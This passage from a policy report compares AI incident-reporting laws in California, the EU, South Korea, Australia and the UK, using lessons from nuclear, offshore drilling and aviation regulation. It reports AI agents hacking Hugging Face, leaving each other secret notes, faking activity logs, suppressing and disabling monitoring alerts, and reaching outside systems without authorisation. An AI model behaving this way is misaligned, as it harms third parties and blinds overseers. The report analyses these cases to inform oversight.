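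The page gives no figures for the reports received. Cal OES's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California register lists no earlier one. According to the statute on CounselStack, the annual report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. A total count would be unlikely to do that, but a description of a single incident might, especially if only one or two companies had reported and readers could guess which one was involved.

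Outsiders cannot read individual reports because the reports are confidential, and they must wait for a total because of the timetable. The total may be zero. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that nobody could yet tell whether any company was following it.

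### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions in the attack between 9 and 13 July. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and 700 joined the attack. They reached five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt.

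SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer comes closest. METR and Redwood Research, research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The act excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. Cal OES could still have concluded that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's testimony also came roughly two weeks before the researchers published their findings.

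The Assembly's paper describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper leaves out deception, so a legislator who relied on it would not have known to ask about the faked logs.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for a stolen laptop but harder to defend for an attack by a company's own models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

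California now appears to agree. On 18 November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The legislature would still have to pass a wider duty, and the details could again narrow it.

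### A lawsuit under older laws

California acted against OpenAI mainly under laws that predate SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

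According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's claims rest on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. A claim under SB 53 that OpenAI had failed to report the Hugging Face attack would have been awkward, because Cal OES had already said the attack was not reportable.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the Attorney General learned of the rest because that office can compel a company to answer questions, whereas SB 53's reporting duty depends on the company deciding that an incident qualifies.

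Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger figure by counting misleading statements to customers instead. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking court orders to change how it works, which would probably matter more to the company than $400,000.

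OpenAI disputes the case. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri describing "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models. Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet decided whether the company broke the law.

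Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have looked for other legal options. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an injunction to stop OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

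Outsiders have made at least one accusation under SB 53 itself. In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That allegation concerned the act's publication duties, and anyone can look for a missing document on a company's website. But only Cal OES and the company know whether a confidential incident report is missing. An authority can therefore check incident reporting easily, as argued earlier, but it is much harder for anyone else.

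### Investigations in Europe and a grace period in Korea

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October. A fine by December would have been very fast for a new regulator whose reach lawyers were already contesting.

Article 55 of the AI Act applies the Act's confidentiality rules to information the office obtains from developers, so outsiders are unlikely to see the incident reports. It may be more useful for the office to publish a decision on a disputed case, such as the Hugging Face attack, than a total for the year, because developers would learn more about their reporting duty from the decision.

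In South Korea, the number of reports would be a poor measure of compliance because of the draft deadline and the grace period. If the science ministry had received none, the reason could be that nothing reportable had happened or that companies saw no reason to hurry.

| Regime | Reports | Investigations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Confidential; first annual account due 1 January 2027 | Attorney General investigated OpenAI from September 2026 | Lawsuit pending under other state laws |
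| European Union | Confidential | AI Office investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October 2026 | Available since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea | 24-hour rule still a draft in August 2026 | Mostly deferred until at least January 2027 | Mostly deferred until at least January 2027 |

### What OpenAI chose to publish

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The company published them over several months, so the delay between incident and publication varied.

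| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI disclosed or confirmed it publicly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 21 July | 8 days after the attack ended |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 29 September, after the prime minister had announced it | 102 days |
| German website | May | September, after Reuters had reported it | More than three months |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack fastest. The victim had detected that attack, whereas Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare incident. A company has less to gain from delaying disclosure when someone else already knows, but three incidents are too few to show that this explains the different disclosure times, and OpenAI also discovered the Medicare incident much later.

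One company's disclosure can lead to another's. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. The models could reach the open internet because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing environment. According to Mission Local, California's SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report these incidents either.

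Voluntary disclosure gave the public far more detail about the Hugging Face attack than a confidential filing would have, but it let OpenAI limit the investigation. METR and Redwood Research examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, praised their report but said there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". A regulator would need to answer that question to check whether a company had met a reporting deadline.

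The public also cannot easily tell whether OpenAI reported any of its published cases under a legal duty. Cal OES has said the law did not require a report in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI could have filed confidential reports on the others.

A discovery that OpenAI announced in October may be a better candidate for an SB 53 report than Hugging Face. Boone writes that agents the company was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were doing work for OpenAI, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply. The company would still have had to decide whether the agents had deceived it, and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it decided that they had not deceived it, Cal OES might have first learned of the case from the public announcement.

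The 19 cases in October and the 27 in the November complaint may have been counted under different definitions, so OpenAI did not necessarily disclose eight more cases in a month. The totals also do not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published nothing. OpenAI searched billions of old runs, and a competitor that never looked would have fewer cases to report.

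### What incident databases count

Public incident databases collect AI failures from news stories and other published accounts. They are useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm. But the AI Incident Database warns that clusters in its roundup for May to July 2026 partly reflect what its researchers chose to look for. One editor saw reports of AI-manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and then searched local coverage for older cases. The search raised the number of entries for Kosovo, and would have done so even if the number of fakes had stayed the same.

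The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort that database's incidents into categories. The project has compared eight models with two expert reviewers to see whether the models classify incidents as consistently as the reviewers do. Better classification would make trends easier to study, but the tracker would still omit incidents that nobody has made public.

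To measure compliance, a researcher would need to know how many incidents met the legal definition and how many of those the company reported on time. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents involving one developer, and the authority received four reports. The developer complied fully if those four were the only incidents that met the definition and it reported them on time, but it failed to report 36 if all 40 met the definition. Newspaper stories rarely establish when a company discovered an incident, and they cannot show what it filed confidentially.

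Even the unit of counting is uncertain, since the Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, 700 attacking agents or 17,600 actions. Many attacks may also never enter an AI database. A hospital, for example, might record an attack launched with a frontier model as ordinary ransomware. A representative of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that it would be "very difficult" to identify which attacks someone had launched with such a model, according to the transcript on CalMatters.

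Databases can still help an authority catch a missed report. Europe's Code of Practice has signatories monitor news reports and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also has them give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. If a database entry describes a serious incident and the AI Office has no matching report, the office can ask the developer why.

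### Duties attached to sites, leases and chips

The infrastructure measures discussed earlier offer no enforcement case to compare with California's. The Trump administration withdrew the lease conditions on federal land and the chip diffusion rule within months in 2025. The Commerce Department's new rule on remote use of chips was only weeks old in early December 2026, and it regulates access to computing power rather than the reporting of AI incidents.

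Australia's Data Centre Expectations are not binding, and Britain's growth zones carry no AI safety duty that a planning authority could enforce. These measures therefore provide no evidence on whether developers report incidents faster when they could lose a site or a licence. Such a threat could work well, since losing a data centre would cost far more than California's maximum fine, but an authority might hesitate to carry it out over one late report.

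### Comparing regimes on this record

If Cal OES announces in January that it received two reports in 2026, while South Korea's ministry received none, the difference would be weak evidence for a separate regime. California had a settled deadline for all of 2026 and has several frontier developers, while South Korea had a draft deadline and a promise of leniency. SB 53 also contains a computing project, so it is not a pure example of a separate statute.

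A fairer comparison would follow one incident through several regimes. From 1 January 2027, when New York's duty begins, the same incident could be reportable in New York, California and the EU, and perhaps in South Korea. With the same developer and facts in each case, researchers could compare when each authority received its report, if the authorities published the dates. This would mostly show how definitions and deadlines affect reporting. To learn whether joining AI duties to data-centre policy makes a difference, researchers would also need a joined regime with a working reporting duty, and Australia's is not due to reach parliament until 2027.

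## Evidence from older industries: reporting by facility operators, and regulators that also promote

Australia and the European Union already require many data centres to report cyber incidents, and a British bill would do the same. These duties mostly cover harm to the data centre or its service, so an operator may have nothing to report when a model running normally inside the building does damage elsewhere. The United States broke up two regulators that also promoted the industries they oversaw, nuclear power in the 1970s and offshore drilling after 2010, but it is hard to show that either industry became safer as a result.

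### Australia's 12-hour and 72-hour reports

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, or SOCI Act, puts reporting duties on whoever is responsible for a critical asset, such as a power station, a hospital or a port. The Department of Home Affairs' *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* (2026) explains the two deadlines:

- 12 hours from becoming aware of an incident that materially disrupts the essential goods or services the asset provides;
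- 72 hours for an incident that affects the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality in some lesser way.

A company can make either report by phone and follow it up in writing. Reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which has a dedicated web form and phone line.

Parts of this drafting would suit an AI law. Under it, unauthorised access counts as an incident even if it was accidental or nobody knows who was responsible. A reporting duty for frontier AI with the same wording would avoid the argument over whether an agent that broke into a portal was "misaligned".

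The reporting period starts when a responsible person at the company knew or should have known of the incident, so the deadline depends partly on the company's own monitoring schedule. In one of the department's examples, a system raises a flag at 4 am. A company with round-the-clock monitoring becomes aware then, but one that checks its systems only during business hours becomes aware at 9 am. An AI developer that reviewed its agents' logs every three months might argue that it could not have known sooner, so this test needs a minimum standard of monitoring.

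Mallesons' *Cybersecurity notification and registration obligations under the SOCI Act* lists critical data storage or processing assets among those with reporting duties. Mondaq's *Critical infrastructure cyber notification obligations* notes that whether a data centre belongs in that class depends on its users. Broadly, the act covers commercial providers that hold data for governments, or important business data for other critical assets. A small data centre that holds a bank's records could have to report, while a much larger one that only trains its owner's models probably would not.

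Even a data centre that falls under the act may have nothing to report when a model running on its servers causes harm. Suppose an AI agent on rented servers in Melbourne hacks into a hospital in Perth and shuts down its patient records. If the hospital is a critical asset, it has 12 hours to report the disruption. The data centre's power, cooling and network worked, and its other customers' data is safe, so its operator does not have to report anything. The agent's developer is not responsible for either asset and has no duty under the act. If the agent had instead taken the data centre's other customers offline, the operator would probably have had to report it.

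### Europe's three stages

The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, covers data-centre and cloud providers. It requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning can be very short, which makes the 24-hour limit more reasonable.

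The European Commission's 2024 rules for digital companies define significant incidents at data centres more precisely. They include a complete outage, service limited for more than an hour, a suspected attack that compromises data, and a breach of the site's physical access controls. All of these are problems at the data centre or with its service.

Considerable damage to other people also counts towards whether an incident is significant under NIS2. But the reporting duty concerns incidents that affect the provider's own services, so the Perth hospital's losses would not clearly oblige a data centre to report. An AI company that also runs a cloud service may itself fall under NIS2. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists NIS2 among several overlapping laws that can apply to AI agents, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it.

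### Britain adds data centres to its cyber law

The United Kingdom classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 but set no minimum cyber-security requirements for them. According to the government's policy paper *Data centres*, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for sites with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The threshold would be 10 MW for a data centre that a company runs solely for its own use.

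The paper's main example is the failure of two data centres serving a National Health Service trust during a heatwave in July 2022. Three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems, and the trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs. Facility reporting handles this kind of failure well, because the operator knows when its cooling has failed and the hospitals need to hear about it quickly.

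The bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Data centres would also have to alert customers if a significant incident may affect them. The proposed definition covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, so it includes near misses. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words.

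The British definition has a catch-all category for any other incident with a significant impact in the UK. This category might cover the hospital break-in if it had been carried out from a data centre in London against a hospital in Leeds. But the data centre's operator would have to report it, and operators often cannot see what their customers' software is doing. If the hospital were in Perth, Australia, the category would not apply, because the impact would be outside the UK.

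British ministers have been trying to cover AI more directly. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control over AI and the reporting of near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks responded that mandatory reporting must come with oversight of what agents do as they run (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026).

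The government then tabled a new clause. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause could bring an AI developer under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company or data centre used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. The clause would add a second trigger to the bill, one that does not depend on where the developer's servers are.

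The bill was still in parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). It had been in development for more than five years (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

The table leaves out the new British clause and shows only the duties of data-centre operators.

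| | Australia: SOCI Act | EU: NIS2 | UK: bill in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data centres | Commercial ones serving governments or other critical assets | Most medium-sized and large providers | 1 MW and above; 10 MW for a company's own use |
| First report | 12 or 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Later reports | Written record after a phone report | 72 hours, then a final report a month later | 72 hours |
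| An agent inside attacks a hospital elsewhere | No report from the operator | Probably no report | Possible, if the impact is in the UK |

### How much goes unreported

Australian infrastructure operators filed 47 mandatory cyber incident reports between April and December 2022, the first nine months of the reporting duty, according to iTnews' *Gov sees 47 mandatory cyber incident reports in nine months*. That is about five a month across sectors from banking to water. Organisations filed 1,205 data-breach notifications under the privacy scheme in 2025, according to GRC Report's *Australia Records Highest-Ever Data Breach Notifications as Cyber Threats Continue to Mount*. The privacy scheme covers many more organisations, so the difference does not prove that infrastructure operators were hiding incidents.

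Better evidence of under-reporting comes from the ASD, which receives the reports. Cyber Daily reported that the ASD had seen a major decrease in how often and in how much detail the private sector reported, particularly critical infrastructure operators. Fewer attacks could explain why there were fewer reports, but not why the reports had become less detailed.

Researchers rarely know how many incidents go unreported, but the FBI could estimate this for the ransomware gang Hive because its agents spent seven months inside the gang's computer systems and could see whom it had attacked. In January 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. Many of them had no legal duty to report, so the figure gives an idea of how few victims report voluntarily, and a mandatory scheme should do better.

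Weak enforcement makes it easier for companies not to report incidents, even when they have a duty to. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) drew on 50 public submissions, 89 survey responses and meetings with more than 600 people. Some companies complained that they were paying to comply while their competitors were not. Slay recommended replacing the "light touch" approach with "the real enforcement of penalties", and reported a concern that cyber reporting was still "largely voluntary and ad hoc". The Department of Home Affairs was more positive in its consultation paper on amending the act, and credited the act with making incident reporting more consistent. Both could be right if the companies that report incidents have become more consistent in how they do it, while others still don't report.

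The ASD also cannot pass a report to the Department of Home Affairs, which enforces the act, unless the company consents. If the company refuses, the department may ask why it has not reported. The "limited use" protections cover information that companies volunteer, but not mandatory reports. The rapid review after the Medicare incident suggested similar protections for AI companies, but Parliament would have to extend them to cover the mandatory reports that the prime minister has promised.

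Facility reporting works well for American nuclear plants, whose operators must notify the regulator of specified events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The regulator staffs its operations centre around the clock and publishes most of the notices. Reporting by the operator suits reactors because a nuclear accident starts at the plant, where the operator has instruments and trained staff watching. But the harm from an AI agent can start on a computer that neither the data centre nor the developer owns.

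### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

If the conflict-of-interest argument is right, a body that has to promote an industry will regulate it too gently. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic example. A 1954 act required it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including scientists at the commission's own laboratories, were challenging its rules on emergency cooling for reactors. Other critics thought it was too lenient on radiation and on where companies could build reactors.

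Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, while a separate agency took over research and development. The NRC kept much of the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules.

Four years later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC despite the separation of the agencies. It also thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

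The inquiry also described an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there and the operators misread what was happening, as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the incident, but neither clearly warned Three Mile Island's operators. The NRC was an independent regulator, yet it did not make good use of the information it had. A new AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake if parliament gave it a reporting deadline to enforce but no analysts to compare reports from different developers.

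After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data, and the industry created its own body to inspect plants and share lessons. American reactors later had far fewer emergency shutdowns. These reforms were a response to the accident rather than to the 1974 split, so the split does not deserve most of the credit. It may have made the reforms easier, since the NRC had no reactor development programme to defend, but we cannot know how reform would have gone under the AEC.

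Japan is a stronger case for separation. Its nuclear safety agency used to be part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator. In 2012 Japan created a more independent regulator, which in 2024 refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it. The old agency might also have refused after Fukushima, but the decision shows that a separate regulator can reject something the industry wants.

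### Breaking up the offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be split up. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety and a separate office collected the revenue.

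*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the national commission that investigated the spill, found a conflict between revenue and safety that dated back to the agency's creation in 1982. It also found problems that reorganising the agency would not fix. The agency had too few inspectors with too little training, and its budget had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. The commission wanted the safety regulator to have a director with a fixed term, partly to protect it from political pressure, but the Interior Department's new safety bureau did not get one.

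*Deep Water* also describes a dispute over incident reporting. The MMS wanted companies to report all unintended releases of gas, since even a small leak can lead to an explosion. Industry objected that this would be too burdensome, and the White House also opposed the agency's efforts. The final 2006 rule covered only releases that forced equipment or a process to shut down. The MMS also promoted drilling, but the opposition that narrowed this rule came from outside the agency. An independent AI regulator could lose the same argument if ministers had to approve its definition of an incident.

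### Whether later studies credit the separation

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, criticised the new drilling regulator in its 2016 report *Oil and Gas Management*. The report found that the safety bureau still relied on policies from before the spill for investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement, more than four years after the reorganisation took effect.

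Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) compared performance ratings across the US government and found that agencies combining regulation with other work tended to score lower than more specialised ones. This supports separation, but the finding is an average and may not hold for a particular agency. Governments may also give combined roles to agencies whose work is already harder, which could explain the lower scores.

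Carrigan's study of the MMS casts doubt on the usual explanation that the agency regulated safety weakly because it also collected revenue. The staff who collected revenue and those who oversaw offshore operations already worked largely apart, so a conflict between them could not explain much of the weak regulation. Congress and successive presidents had wanted more drilling, and the agency responded to them. Splitting an agency can also make coordination worse when one half needs information held by the other. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its planned regulator face the same risk.

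The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, when Congress removed the promotional duty after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation in 2020 blamed both Boeing and poor FAA oversight, including the agency's reliance on Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. A regulator can be too close to a company even without a duty to promote it, particularly when the company has most of the expertise, and frontier AI regulators will have the same problem.

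The evidence supports not giving the AI regulator investment targets, but mainly as a precaution. Its staffing, funding and protection from ministerial pressure probably matter at least as much.

### Reporting near misses to someone other than the enforcer

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

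The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 to catch such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a problem.
2. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details.
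3. NASA warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and adds many of the reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA finds a violation by other means, it generally waives the penalty for someone who filed within 10 days, provided the violation was inadvertent.

The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and accidents have their own mandatory reporting rules. The confidential system therefore supplements the enforceable duty to report. NASA has received more than two million reports, which strongly suggests that pilots do not expect the system to be used against them. However, the reports cannot show how often an error happens, because filing is voluntary.

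An AI version would need some changes because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. Removing a name usually hides one pilot among many, but a company might still be identifiable. The receiving body could publish patterns across several companies instead of single cases, but this would be slower and less detailed.

The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, whereas the duties discussed so far fall on companies. This could help when staff know about an incident that executives do not want to disclose, as unnamed OpenAI employees alleged over the German website. An engineer could tell the AI Safety Institute about an agent that had switched off its monitoring, and the institute could warn other developers. The company would still have to report the incident to the regulator if it met the legal definition. Australia's cyber arrangements already partly separate reporting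 from enforcement, since companies report to the ASD and another body enforces the act.

### The same statute, and a mine that cannot move

The nuclear and drilling cases provide evidence about separating regulators but almost none about separating statutes. The NRC still licenses reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law that had charged the AEC with both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Salazar broke up the MMS by departmental order, and the two new bureaus continued to lease and regulate the seabed under the same 1953 act. An Australian minister could cite both cases in favour of an independent AI regulator and still put that regulator's powers in a data-centre bill.

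The comparison with AI is weaker on jurisdiction. A nuclear company that wants to sell power in Pennsylvania generally needs a reactor close enough to the grid, so the regulator can inspect it, shut it down and question its staff. Drilling companies are more mobile. The Deepwater Horizon was built in South Korea and flew the Marshall Islands flag, but BP needed an American lease to drill for oil in American waters. AI developers depend much less on any one place. If Australia refuses a developer a site, the company loses some computing capacity but not necessarily its Australian customers.

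Slay's review suggests that Australian infrastructure law is already having trouble with this. Submissions and meetings showed broad support for bringing AI services and the largest cloud providers under the SOCI Act, and Slay listed whether incident reporting should cover offshore operations as one of the issues to examine.

A country that extends its law to developers abroad may be unable to inspect them there, and they can respond by withholding their products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no dedicated AI statute at the time, so such a law cannot explain the British delays. Regulation may explain some of the difference between the UK and EU figures, but that difference is small enough that a narrow duty to report incidents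 seems unlikely to drive many developers away.
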